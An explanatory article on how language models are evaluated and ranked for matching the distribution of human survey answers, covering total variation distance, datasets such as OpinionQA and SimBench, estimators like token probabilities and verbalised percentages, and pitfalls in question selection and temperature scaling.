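# How language models are ranked on matching the distribution of human answers

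## What it means to match a distribution of human answers

Distributional alignment is how closely a language model's distribution over a question's answer options matches the distribution of answers in a human group. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and assign probabilities to what comes next. Since 2023, several research teams have tested whether these models can reproduce how people split on a survey question, and some have ranked models by how close they come. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) named the task in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, and *Speak vs. Know* (2026) uses their term.

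Each test item pairs a question that has fixed answer options with a group of people who answered it, such as US Democrats or adults in Japan. The reference distribution is the share of the group that chose each option. The model produces its own shares for the same question and group, and the evaluator measures how far they are from the reference distribution, without treating any option as correct.

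The distribution of answers depends on who is asked as well as on how the question is worded. Meister and colleagues cite an international survey that asked whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable, not a moral issue, or dependent on the situation. In Pakistan, 95% of respondents chose "morally unacceptable" and 1% chose "morally acceptable". In Japan, 6% chose "morally unacceptable" and 67% chose "morally acceptable". A model that reproduced the Japanese distribution perfectly would therefore be a very poor match for the Pakistani one.

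### Total variation distance

Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked respondents how important believing in God is to being good and moral. In the two-option version that Meister and colleagues print, 54.8% answered "important" and 45.2% "not important". If a model answered "important" every time, an evaluator who looked only at the most common human answer would mark it right, even though the model never gave the answer that nearly half of the respondents chose.

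Total variation distance puts a number on that failure. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same options, it is half the sum of the absolute differences between them:

$$\text{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |P(i) - Q(i)|$$

Here $i$ runs over the answer options. For the model that always answers "important", the sum is |0.548 − 1| + |0.452 − 0| = 0.904, and half of that is 0.452. This means 45.2% of Pew's respondents would have to switch answers for the survey's distribution to match the model's. The sum is halved because it counts each of these people twice, as an excess on one option and as a shortfall on another. The distance ranges from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they share no option. It is 0.89 between the Japanese and Pakistani answers about alcohol, and 0.28 between the Japanese and British answers.

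This measure can rank guesses differently from a count of right answers. On the God question, a model that reversed the two shares, giving 45.2% to "important" and 54.8% to "not important", would name the wrong majority. Its distance would still be only 0.096, about a fifth of the distance for the model that named the right majority but gave the minority no share. A guess of 50% for each option requires no knowledge of Americans or religion, and its distance is 0.048. It does well partly because the respondents happened to split almost evenly, but it shows that a small distance on one question is weak evidence that a model knows how people answer. The usual precaution is to report the model's error next to the uniform baseline, which is the error of a guess that gives every option the same share.

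### From one question to a score

A ranking needs one figure for many questions and groups. Meister and colleagues define distributional alignment as an average of total variation distances:

$$\mathcal{A}(Y, \hat{Y}_{S,\mathcal{O}}) = \frac{1}{|G|\,|Q|} \sum_{g \in G} \sum_{q \in Q} \text{TV}(y_{g,q}, \hat{y}_{g,q})$$

$G$ is the set of groups and $Q$ is now the set of questions, with sizes $|G|$ and $|Q|$. For group $g$ and question $q$, $y_{g,q}$ is the reference distribution, a list with one share per answer option, and $\hat{y}_{g,q}$ is the model's estimate of that list. The evaluator computes TV, the total variation distance from above, separately for each pair of group and question. $Y$ contains all the reference distributions, and $\hat{Y}_{S,\mathcal{O}}$ contains all of the model's estimates.

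The subscript $S$ on $\hat{Y}$ is the steering method, the information that the evaluator gives the model about whose answers to predict. The subscript $\mathcal{O}$ is the estimator, the procedure that turns the model's output into a distribution over the options (Meister and colleagues call it a distribution expression method). Changing either one changes the model's $\hat{Y}$ and therefore its score. A condition is one combination of dataset, steering method and estimator, and a value of $\mathcal{A}$ describes a model under one condition. An overall figure for the model requires averaging across conditions.

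Despite its name, $\mathcal{A}$ is an average error, so lower values are better. Other teams have built scores where higher values are better, so readers comparing papers have to check the direction of each score.

The evaluator calculates the distance on each question before averaging, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel. A model that puts 20 percentage points too many on "agree" for one yes-or-no item and 20 too few on the next scores 0.20, whereas averaging the raw shares first would have shown no error. Every group counts equally, whatever its size in the population. The average does not show how the error varies between groups. A model with an error of 0.05 for one group and 0.35 for another scores 0.20, the same as a model with 0.20 for both, although the difference matters to anyone studying the second group.

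### Three neighbouring tasks

Papers on simulated respondents report several kinds of success, and it is easy to read one as another.

Matching a distribution is most often confused with picking the majority answer. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) shows the difference clearly with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time that typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. Its answers gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. The researchers also compared the model with an artificially sharpened version of each political group's answers, which shifted weight towards the most popular option. The model's output came close to the sharpened views of liberals and moderates. Comparing only majority answers would have made the model seem highly representative of Democrats, even though its output showed very little of the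 disagreement among them.

Matching the average answer has the same weakness. *Beyond Averages* (2026) includes an artificial predictor that puts all of its weight on the human mean, so it matches the average exactly but has no spread.

Predicting one individual's answer is a separate problem from matching a group's distribution, and doing better at one can mean doing worse at the other. If nothing is known about a respondent to the God question, the best guess is "important", which is right 54.8% of the time, but a model that guesses this for everybody has a distributional error of 0.452. A model that guesses at random in the proportions 54.8 to 45.2 reproduces the group's distribution over many draws, but is right about individuals only 50.5% of the time. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found this separation in real survey data. Its language models did no better than simple statistical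 baselines at guessing individual answers, and usually did worse. Yet when the researchers asked directly for a group's distribution on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, the results were almost identical to the human shares. A good score on distributional alignment is therefore no evidence that a model can predict a particular person's answers.

A model given a survey question with no group specified still produces a distribution over the options, and researchers often call this the model's opinion. Santurkar and colleagues use the word for brevity but do not think language models hold opinions; in their view, the outputs reflect the opinions of the people involved in the models' design. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) puts the word in quotation marks and uses the model's answer with no country named as a baseline for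 measuring whether naming one moves the model closer to that country's respondents.

A model's answer to a question can change greatly when the prompt asks how a particular group would answer. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports a model's answers to a question about sex between unmarried adults. With no country in the prompt, the model, from the AI company Anthropic, gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. When asked how someone from Russia would answer, it gave that option 73.9%. About 31% of Russian respondents had chosen it. An evaluator can score either output against the Russian data, but the first error shows that the model's default answers do not resemble those of Russians, while the second shows that its estimate of Russians is wrong, in this case by exaggerating a stereotype.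 Rankings of models on matching a named group measure the second kind of error, and a person could do well at that task while disagreeing with everyone in the group.

### Who wants such rankings

People who run surveys have the most practical need for models that match the distribution of human answers. Large surveys are slow and expensive, and a trial run on a language model could show which questions need work before anyone pays for interviews. *Speak vs. Know* lists this among the current uses, along with simulations of societies made up of many artificial agents. Both uses depend more on how answers are split than on which answer is most common. If a model gives the majority answer to every question, survey designers can't use it to find the questions that divide people, and a society simulated with it will lack the disagreement found in a real one.

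Concerns about the models themselves are another reason to measure this match. Durmus and colleagues fear that a model whose output favours some groups' opinions could make people's opinions more alike, since so many people use the same few systems. Other researchers want models to be "distributionally pluralistic", meaning that their answers vary in proportion to the views of a population, and need to measure whether training has brought a model closer to that goal.

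Most of the researchers who built these measures have been wary of treating them as a competition. Santurkar and colleagues intend theirs as a way to understand models and warn against optimising for it indiscriminately, since a model could score perfectly by matching a group with racist views. Meister and colleagues publish a leaderboard but decline to name a threshold at which a simulation would be safe to use. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, advise against relying on simulated people wherever a mistake could do harm. They also object that replacing human participants, however accurately, takes away a chance for marginalised communities to shape decisions that affect them.

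### From OpinionQA to SimBench

This line of work took its present form with OpinionQA, a dataset that Santurkar and colleagues released in March 2023. They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew's US polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and compared the models' answers with those of the US public and 60 groups within it. They estimated each model's distribution of answers from its token probabilities, the probabilities it assigns to the option letters as the next token (the unit of text that a model predicts).

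Three months later Durmus and colleagues extended the method to other countries with a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA, again using token probabilities. They tested a single Anthropic model to see which countries' answers its output resembled most, so the study did not compare models, although people sometimes cite it as if it did. Their formula allows for any number of models, and later researchers have used the dataset to rank models.

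By 2024 researchers had confidently claimed both that language models could simulate demographic groups and that they could not. Meister and colleagues suspected that part of the disagreement came from differences in measurement, so they varied the main design choices together, with five models on three datasets. Besides using token probabilities, they asked the model to write out 30 sampled answers in a row (the sequence estimator) and to state the percentages (a verbalised distribution). They also gave the model either no information about the group, a group label, or a label with examples of the group's past answers. All five models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones have since replaced them. The scores, published in unusually detailed tables, are still useful, mainly as evidence about the method.

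SimBench, which Hu and colleagues released in 2025, widened the range of tasks. It combines 20 datasets in one format, covering opinion polls, moral dilemmas, risky choices, personality questionnaires and ratings of jokes, and reports scores for 45 models. Its estimator is token probabilities for base models, which have only been trained to continue text, and verbalised distributions for models further trained to follow instructions.

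*CogGym* (2026) runs similar tests on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. It reports how closely each model matches people's average response separately from how closely it matches the whole distribution, so a model can rank differently on the two measures.

### Five choices behind every ranking

Ranking models this way involves five choices: which human answers to use as the reference, how to get a distribution from the model, what to tell the model about the group, which distance measure to use and what to compare the result with, and how to average the results. The four main projects made these choices differently.

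| | Reference data | Estimator | Steering | Distance and baselines | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santurkar and colleagues | Pew polls of US adults | Token probabilities | None, or a description of the group | Wasserstein distance, which counts a near miss on an ordered scale as a smaller error; compared with gaps between human groups | Over questions |
| Durmus and colleagues | Two cross-national surveys | Token probabilities | None, a named country, or a translated question | Jensen–Shannon distance, turned into a similarity; compared across countries | Over questions, for each country |
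| Meister and colleagues | Samples from both earlier datasets, plus ratings of books | Token probabilities, sequence, verbalised | None, a group label, or a label with past answers | Total variation distance; uniform and majority guesses alongside | Over questions and groups, then over datasets and the two kinds of steering |
| Hu and colleagues | 20 datasets of surveys and experiments | Token probabilities or verbalised, by type of model | A description of the population or group | Total variation distance, rescaled so that a uniform guess scores 0 | Over test cases, then over two parts of the benchmark |

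## The human answers used as the reference

To build a reference distribution, an evaluator has to combine many individual answers. Santurkar and colleagues write this step as

$$D_H(q) = \sum_{h \in H} w_h F(h,q)$$

$H$ is the set of respondents. $F(h,q)$ is a list with a 1 for the option that person $h$ chose on question $q$ and a 0 for every other option. Each person has a weight $w_h$, and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, $D_H(q)$ is the share of respondents who chose each option. Pollsters often use unequal weights to correct a sample with too many people of one kind. To get the views of Democrats, the evaluator applies the same formula to the Democrats in the sample.

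The datasets behind the rankings differ mainly in who belongs to $H$ and in which questions the evaluators kept.

### Polls in the United States and abroad

OpinionQA comes from the American Trends Panel, a series of Pew polls of people across the US. Santurkar and colleagues took 15 of these polls, each with about 100 questions and typically thousands of respondents, and used Pew's weights. One question asks how much the ease of legally obtaining guns contributes to gun violence. Respondents can choose one of four answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all", or refuse to answer. The researchers left refusals out of the distributions and compared them separately, so the reference describes only people who answered.

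Meister and colleagues use 100 OpinionQA questions and six of the 60 groups: Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black people and White people. They drew the questions at random from the 500 that were chosen for OpinionQA's own steering tests because subgroups often disagree on them.

GlobalOpinionQA draws on two cross-national surveys, the World Values Survey and the Pew Global Attitudes Survey. Durmus and colleagues published only the share of respondents in each country who gave each answer, so the dataset can't be used to compare groups within a country, such as young and old respondents in Japan. Meister and colleagues cut the countries from 138 to 19 by keeping those with responses to at least 600 other questions, because they needed many past answers to choose from for their prompts. The 19 are therefore the countries that the two surveys have covered most fully, and a score on them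 may not carry over to the 119 that were excluded.

Meister and colleagues then chose the 100 questions with the most disagreement between countries, but how they measured disagreement is uncertain because they describe it in two ways. In the body of the paper, they measure it by the distance between text embeddings of the questions. (A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that similar texts get similar lists.) In the appendix, they measure it by total variation distance.

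The first description can't be right, because two countries that answered the same question share the same question text, so the distance between the embeddings would be zero however differently people answered. The researchers did use embeddings to find similar questions for their prompts, and the phrase may have been carried over from there by mistake. Meister and colleagues posted the preprint in November 2024 and had not revised it by January 2026, so there is no corrected version to check. Total variation is the likelier rule, and the questions are consistent with it. Two countries can be far apart under that measure only if at least one of them has lopsided answers, and the uniform baseline on these questions is 0.486, compared with 0.363 over all three datasets.

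If they did use total variation, errors in the data are a concern. *llm global opinions*, the copy of the dataset on Hugging Face (a site where researchers share models and data), includes an item that mixes answer options from several questions, such as one about defeating terrorism with military force and another about coronavirus cases. The United States entry has 54% for a statement that working with other countries can solve many national problems. Sweden's has 0% for that statement and 31% for the one about coronavirus cases. The distance between the two countries is 0.99, nearly the maximum, although their respondents were evidently not answering the same question. A search for the largest disagreements would rank this item near the top. It may be among the 100, and anyone who selects questions this way should read them first.

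### Ratings of books

Meister and colleagues collected the answers for their third dataset, NYT Book Opinions, themselves. They wanted a subject on which tastes differ but that is less directly about politics or culture, so they took 235 books from a New York Times list of the best of the past two decades. They recruited 346 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each person saw the title, author, genre and a short summary of 26 books and rated how likely they were to read each one on a four-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The groups are Democrats, Republicans, men and women.

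As you might guess, Republicans were keener than Democrats on *Redeployment*, a collection of stories by a former Marine who served in Iraq, and Democrats were keener on Barack Obama's *A Promised Land*. Across all the books, the researchers report a Cohen's kappa of 0.05 between the parties and 0.15 between men and women. Kappa is 1 when two sides always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. Low values could mean that the groups have different tastes, but they could also result from having few raters per book, since chance alone would then make two groups with identical tastes look different. Computing kappa between two random halves of the same party would help distinguish these explanations.

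Meister and colleagues report 18 ratings per book for each group. That fits the parties, with 165 Democrats and 172 Republicans. But the sample had 131 men and 206 women, which works out to about 14 ratings per book from men and 23 from women. With 18 ratings, one changed rating moves a share by more than 5 percentage points, so even a perfect model would show some error against this reference.

### Twenty datasets in one format

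SimBench uses data that others had already collected. Hu and colleagues searched the main archives of social and behavioural science and traced the data behind key papers. They looked for datasets with many participants and a licence that allows redistribution. The questions had to make sense on their own, have fixed or ordered answers, and exist in English or in a validated translation. They preferred datasets that nobody had used to test simulation by language models, but kept some familiar ones, including OpinionQA, to allow comparison with earlier work.

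The tasks are of four kinds:

- **Decisions.** Participants say what they would do in a hypothetical situation, such as whether to divert a train from a track with five people on it to one with two.
- **Self-assessment.** They pick the description that fits them best. Hu and colleagues count opinion polls here, along with personality questionnaires.
- **Judgement.** They choose a label for something outside themselves, for instance a rating for a joke.
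- **Problem-solving.** They answer a factual question, and the reference is the share of people who picked each answer, right or wrong.

On problem-solving questions, a model is scored on how closely it matches people's answers, including their wrong ones. If half of the participants got a question wrong, a model that puts all its probability on the correct answer has an error of 0.5. To score well, a model must estimate what people don't know, which is a different skill from knowing a group's opinions, such as how Republicans feel about guns.

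To fit the datasets into one format, Hu and colleagues gave every option a letter, sorted the continuous joke ratings into bins and merged answer options where they thought it appropriate. Each question has at most 26 options, and usually fewer than 10. For most datasets, they had the individual answers and computed the share each option received, applying survey weights where they could.

Each question has a default target, which combines the answers of everyone in its dataset. Where a dataset records people's backgrounds, Hu and colleagues also computed targets for participants who share one attribute, such as an age band. There were 10,930,271 combinations of question and group, too many to run, so they made two smaller sets.

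The population split has 7,167 test cases, all with the default target. Hu and colleagues cap each dataset at 500, so OpinionQA can supply at most about a third of its 1,498 questions, although they describe the split as covering every question in the 20 datasets. The grouped split has 6,343 cases from five large surveys: OpinionQA, Afrobarometer, Latinobarómetro, the European Social Survey and the International Social Survey Programme. The researchers judged that only these have enough participants to give reliable shares within a single demographic group. The benchmark leaves out combinations of groups, such as women aged 30 to 49, because even these surveys are too small for them. For the grouped split, the researchers selected questions whose answers vary significantly between groups.

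### What choosing divisive questions does to a score

Questions are selected for these benchmarks as "contentious" if different groups answer them differently, even if people within a group mostly agree. For example, Pakistanis nearly all agree on the question about alcohol, but their answers differ from those of Japanese respondents.

Choosing such questions makes sense for testing whether a model knows how groups differ. It also changes what a low error requires. Suppose two groups have reference distributions $P_1$ and $P_2$, and a model gives the same estimate $Q$ for both. Then

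$$\frac{\text{TV}(P_1,Q) + \text{TV}(P_2,Q)}{2} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{TV}(P_1,P_2)}{2}$$

because going from $P_1$ to $P_2$ by way of $Q$ can't be shorter than going directly. Japan and Pakistan are 0.89 apart on alcohol, so a model that ignores the country has an average error of at least 0.445 on the two, however much it knows about the world as a whole. Where two groups are only 0.04 apart, ignoring the difference between them can cost as little as 0.02.

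This can change which model looks better. In the following invented example, two models estimate the percentage of Democrats and Republicans who answer "yes" to two questions. Model A's estimates match the national split but are the same for both parties. Model B's estimates lean the right way for each party but exaggerate the lean.

| | True share, Democrats / Republicans | Model A's estimates | A's error | Model B's estimates | B's error |
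|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 62% / 58% | 60% / 60% | 0.02 | 75% / 45% | 0.13 |
| Divisive question | 80% / 30% | 55% / 55% | 0.25 | 85% / 25% | 0.05 |

A benchmark full of divisive questions would rank B first, while a survey team with mostly ordinary questions would be better off with A. So scores on selected questions don't estimate performance on ordinary ones. They could understate it, because a model that ignores the group can make larger errors on divisive questions, or overstate it, because people write more about divisive subjects and a model may have learned more about them.

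SimBench partly separates the two skills by testing predictions for everyone in a dataset in its population split and for particular groups in its grouped split. A reader who cares about only one skill should look at the matching split's score before the average of the two.

The selection of questions also makes one of Meister and colleagues' findings harder to interpret. They report that both models and people adapt to a named group more easily on OpinionQA than on the book ratings, and suggest this is because taste in books reveals someone's values less directly. But they took the OpinionQA questions from a set chosen for disagreement between groups, and describe no such filter for the books. If Democrats and Republicans feel much the same about most of the 235 books, knowing the party would do little to help predict the answers, whatever the subject. A fairer comparison would use political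 questions drawn at random, or only the books that divide the groups most.

Selecting the questions with the largest observed gaps also favours gaps that chance has widened, so these gaps would probably shrink somewhat if pollsters repeated the survey. This hardly matters with thousands of respondents, but the effect is larger for small groups within a survey.

### Whose answers the numbers represent

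Pew recruits its panel carefully and supplies weights to correct the remaining sampling biases. The book raters are an opt-in sample of people who volunteered for paid online studies. About 61% of those whose sex the researchers report are women. If 40% of women and 20% of men were very likely to read some book, the raw share in such a sample would be 32%, and weighting the sexes equally would lower it to 30%. This small correction is possible because the researchers know each person's sex. Weights can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as whatever makes a person sign up for paid surveys.

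The same group label can refer to different people in different datasets. When Meister and colleagues ask a model to answer as Democrats would, the correct answer comes from Pew's weighted sample of Democrats for OpinionQA and from Democrats on Prolific for the books. A model could be right about Democrats in general and still lose points on the books. Hu and colleagues reduce this problem by describing the people who took part, for example as US-based workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Eight of their 20 datasets use representative sampling. Their benchmark reaches more than 130 countries, and only 27.9% of the data comes from the US, Canada, the UK, Australia and New Zealand, but they acknowledge that it does not represent any single population.

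Public opinion also changes after a survey is taken. OpinionQA was released in March 2023, so its answers are now more than three years old. If opinion on a question has changed since the survey, a model that correctly describes current opinion will have a larger error than one that describes opinion at the time. Evaluators could avoid some of this error by putting the survey date in the prompt.

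The model and the respondents may also read a question in different languages. OpinionQA is in English and about Americans, so both read the same words. For GlobalOpinionQA, the *Dataset Card for GlobalOpinionQA* lists English as the only language. Hu and colleagues also use the official English version of every question, including those that respondents answered in another language, so that a model's command of other languages does not affect its score. As a result, the model predicts answers to a wording that many of the respondents never saw. If the original and the translation differ in tone, part of the measured error comes from the translation. Hu and colleagues suggest studying the effect of the prompt's language in future work.

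### Whether the models have seen the answers

These datasets are public, so a language model's training data may have included them, and a low error could come from a memorized table. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that their task largely mitigates it, because the model has to predict a distribution for a whole group and is given no examples.

Their argument is good for data that circulates as individual responses. A model trained on thousands of rows from a survey file would still need to add up the rows for one age band to get the target, which language models are unlikely to do from memory. The argument is much weaker where the shares themselves are public. GlobalOpinionQA lists the exact numbers a model has to predict, by country, next to the question. News reports on polls also print percentages, often broken down by party.

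A model that knows published poll results may be useful to someone who wants to know what Americans thought in 2021. But survey designers need predictions for new questions, and a score that rests on memory will overstate how well a model makes them. The version of GPT-4 that Meister and colleagues tested dates from June 2023, before they had collected any book ratings, so it can't have memorised them. Newer models may have, because the researchers have since released the dataset. A cleaner test would compare a model's error on surveys conducted after its training data ends with its error on older ones.

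### What fixed answer options leave out

All of these references consist of answers to multiple-choice questions or ratings on a scale. Santurkar and colleagues were drawn to opinion polls partly because survey experts have already chosen the topics and worked on the wording, and because fixed options are easy to put to a model. Meister and colleagues point out that this format can oversimplify an opinion or even change it, and that language models have expressed different opinions when asked to write freely. They still decided against using long written answers, because models refuse to write at length on some controversial subjects, it is unclear how people would naturally ask a model for an opinion, and automatic grading of free text has its own costs and biases.

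The number of options also affects the error. Suppose 30% of people answer "strongly agree", 30% "agree", 20% "disagree" and 20% "strongly disagree", while a model puts 60% on "strongly agree" and 40% on "strongly disagree". The total variation distance is 0.5. If an evaluator merges the four options into "agree" and "disagree", both distributions become 60% to 40% and the distance falls to 0, even though the model gave no weight to the two moderate answers. Merging options can never increase the distance, so the merging in SimBench can make some questions easier. It also means that a question with two options is not directly comparable to one with ten.

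Survey answers also record only what people are willing to report. Meister and colleagues mention social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that look good to others. SimBench's decision tasks record what people expect they would do with the train or the gamble, which may differ from what they would actually do. A model that matches these answers perfectly reproduces how people fill in questionnaires, but evidence about their behaviour must come from other sources.

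## Reading a distribution out of a model

The reference distribution is a list of shares, so the evaluator needs the same kind of list from the model. For a question with four options, they can read the model's probabilities for the letters A to D, ask for one answer many times and count the results, ask for 30 answers in a row, or ask what percentage of the group would choose each option. These estimators can give very different lists for the same model and question, so the choice of estimator can change how the models rank.

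### Token probabilities

To use token probabilities, the evaluator asks for a single letter and records the probability the model assigns to each letter as the next token. Hu and colleagues end their prompt with an opening bracket, so that a letter is the natural continuation. Some probability may still go to tokens that are not options. If A gets 0.54, B gets 0.36 and other tokens get 0.10, the evaluator can drop the other tokens and divide by 0.90, which gives 60% for A and 40% for B. Hu and colleagues found that their base models put little probability on other tokens. Even Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, put as much as 98% on the options.

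The method takes little compute, because one run of the model gives the whole distribution without sampling error. But it requires access to the token probabilities, which some companies don't provide. Meister and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, Llama 3 70B from Meta, and Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic, but they have no token probabilities for the Claude models because Anthropic doesn't show them to users.

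Token probabilities measure how often the model would give each letter if it answered immediately, but chat models often write something else before the letter. Meister and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues, who found that the first-token probabilities of models trained to follow instructions don't match the answers these models write out.

Even when a model does answer with a letter, it tends to put nearly all of its probability on one or two options, especially after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. Hu and colleagues explain this by what each stage of training minimises. A base model learns to predict text, which means making the Kullback–Leibler divergence

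$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

as small as possible, where $p$ is the distribution in the training text and $q$ is the model's. This quantity becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to something that occurs often. The later training minimises $D_{KL}(q\,\|\,\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is a target that favours highly rewarded answers. With the model's distribution now in first place, ignoring part of the target costs much less. Suppose the target is 60% to 40% and the model puts 99% on the first option. The first divergence is 1.18 and the second is only 0.46.

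### Repeated single answers

An evaluator without access to the probabilities can ask the same question many times in separate conversations and count the answers. The result depends on temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. At a temperature of 1, the model draws each token according to its probability, so the share of each answer approaches its token probability and the distribution is just as concentrated. At 0, the model always picks the most likely token, so it normally gives the same answer every time. The method also works for models that reason in writing before they answer, whose first token may not indicate their final choice.

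The drawback of collecting repeated answers is the number of calls. If a model is evenly split between two options, the share estimated from 30 answers will be off by about 0.07 on average. Reducing that error to 0.01 takes about 1,600 answers for each combination of question and group. With 100 questions and six groups, as in Meister and colleagues' part of OpinionQA, this comes to 960,000 calls per model. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked models for their preferences among 300 US airports. They judged both repeated answers and token probabilities infeasible at that scale.

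### Temperature scaling

An evaluator who has the token probabilities can flatten them afterwards. Temperature scaling raises each probability $p_i$ to the power $1/\tau$ and divides by the total:

$$\hat{y}_i(\tau) = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

With $\tau = 1$, nothing changes. With $\tau = 4$, a split of 98% to 2% becomes 73% to 27%, and a very large $\tau$ gives every option almost the same share. The most likely option stays the same, so scaling can't correct a model that gets the majority answer wrong.

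The model's score depends on how the evaluator chooses $\tau$. Meister and colleagues chose the value that brought the model's distributions closest to the human answers, separately for each dataset and steering method. GPT-4's average error fell from 0.550 to 0.273, and GPT-3.5's from 0.455 to 0.296. But comparing these results with the other estimators is unfair, because those estimators had no access to the human answers. Although a single number can't store hundreds of distributions, a $\tau$ fitted this way carries information about how evenly people's answers are spread, which is what the raw probabilities get most wrong. A fair test would choose $\tau$ on some questions and score the model on others.

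A second problem is that the procedure evidently didn't find the $\tau$ that minimises the published error for Llama 3 70B. Scaling lowered the model's error only from 0.495 to 0.469, still well above the uniform baseline of 0.363. A large enough $\tau$ turns almost any set of probabilities into a uniform guess, so the best $\tau$ should do at least about as well as that baseline. On GlobalOpinionQA with only a group label, scaling even raised the error from 0.462 to 0.546, although $\tau = 1$ would have left it unchanged. Using the answers to fit $\tau$ makes the scaled scores too generous, but the poor fit also pushes them in the other direction.

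### Thirty answers in one output

With the sequence estimator, the evaluator asks the model to write 30 simulated answers as a string of letters, then counts how often each letter appears. This takes one call and doesn't require access to probabilities. Meister and colleagues took the idea from work on synthetic data, where researchers often ask for a batch of examples at once to get more variety.

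A model that writes 30 answers in one output, unlike one that answers 30 separate times, can see the letters it has already written and correct an excess of A's by writing more B's. What Meister and colleagues call the discretisation error, the average distance between the human distribution and 30 random draws from it, is 0.115. A model could do much better than this by allotting its letters carefully, because with four options some string of 30 letters always comes within 0.034 of the human shares. A model that knew the exact distribution and drew from it at random would average 0.115. The estimator therefore rewards correct totals, even from a model that cannot behave randomly.

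Many models can't reliably produce the string. When Meister and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B for it, the model followed the instructions 3% of the time, compared with 97% when they asked for percentages. Llama 3 8B succeeded 45% of the time with the string and 40% with percentages, and two small coding models almost never succeeded at either. Meister and colleagues compared only five models that could do both, so their ranking excludes models for which the choice of estimator would have mattered most.

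### Stated percentages

For a verbalised distribution, the evaluator asks the model what percentage of the group would choose each option. Hu and colleagues asked for whole numbers adding up to 100 in a fixed format, and rescaled them if the total was wrong. They first set the temperature to 0. If a program couldn't read the output, they retried up to five times at temperature 1, and every model eventually gave a usable answer. A model can follow the format and still estimate poorly, as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct did when it scored −12 on SimBench, where a uniform guess scores 0 and a perfect match scores 100.

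A verbalised distribution requires only one short output and no access to probabilities, so evaluators can use it with almost any chat model. It measures what the model writes when someone asks it about the group, so it is similar to asking a pollster for an estimate. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the percentages doesn't seem to help. When Hu and colleagues tried it, GPT-4.1's score fell from 34.6 to 33.1 and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 32.9 to 33.2.

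The percentages can change from one call to the next. Huang and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B 20 times which destinations a traveller from Indianapolis would prefer. A single answer gave some probability to 19 airports, while the 20 answers together named 32. The top choices varied less. Across four departure airports and three sizes of Llama, the top five airports in two answers had an average overlap of 0.72, where overlap is the number of airports on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists that share four of their five airports have an overlap of 0.67. A survey question with four options leaves less room for variation, but averaging a few calls is an easy precaution.

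### A coin with a known bias

A model's distribution may be wrong because the model lacks information about how the group answers, or because the estimator fails to recover information the model has. Meister and colleagues separated these causes by giving GPT-4 a biased coin's probability of heads and asking it to simulate a flip. The prompt contained the correct distribution, so the task required no knowledge of the world.

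When a prompt gave GPT-4 the bias of a coin, its token probabilities for the flip were far from that bias, although temperature scaling brought them closer. The results were much more accurate when GPT-4 stated the distribution or wrote a sequence of 30 flips. Stating the distribution is easy because the model only has to copy a number from the prompt. But the token probabilities were wrong even though the prompt contained the right distribution, so poor token probabilities on a survey question are weak evidence that a model doesn't know how people answer.

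The failure may occur because models are trained to give the single best answer. If a coin comes up heads 60% of the time, "heads" is the best guess for any one flip, just as the majority answer is for any one survey respondent. A model trained this way would give that answer nearly every time, and its only error would be that its answers don't vary as coin flips do.

Meister and colleagues also looked at the probability of heads at each position in the sequences. A real coin has the same probability at every flip, but GPT-4's probability varied by position. So the model can produce a plausible total without any of its individual choices having the right probability. Its sequences are good enough for counting the letters, but not for treating each letter as an independent respondent.

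### The knowledge-to-simulation gap

To measure how much worse a model is at writing sample answers than at stating percentages, Meister and colleagues compare its average errors on the two tasks:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{E_{\text{seq}} - E_{\text{verb}}}{E_{\text{verb}}}$$

Here $E_{\text{seq}}$ is the model's average error when it writes sequences, and $E_{\text{verb}}$ is its average error when it states percentages. Meister and colleagues call the result the knowledge-to-simulation gap. It is 0 if the errors are equal, and 50% if the error is half as large again when the model writes a sequence. The following figures are averages over all three datasets and both kinds of steering:

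| Model | Error, verbalised | Error, sequence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 21% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | 21% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 35% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | 44% |

Every model did worse when it had to write out a sequence of answers than when it stated percentages. But the size of the gap is a poor basis for choosing between models, because it is a ratio. A model with an error of 0.60 on both tasks would have a gap of 0 and rank first, despite being useless for either. GPT-3.5 ranks first in the table largely because it was the worst of the five at stating percentages. Claude 3 Opus ranks last, but its sequences were about as accurate as GPT-3.5's and its stated percentages were much better.

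Even a model with no weakness in sampling could show a gap. If its stated percentages were exactly right and it drew 30 answers from them at random, the sequence would have an error of about 0.115 by chance, and the formula would divide by zero. Chance adds less at the error levels in the table, because the model's mistakes about the group are larger than the sampling error, but the figures don't show how much of each gap is due to chance. Longer sequences would help separate chance from a real weakness in sampling, because chance error shrinks as the sequence grows and the weakness would remain.

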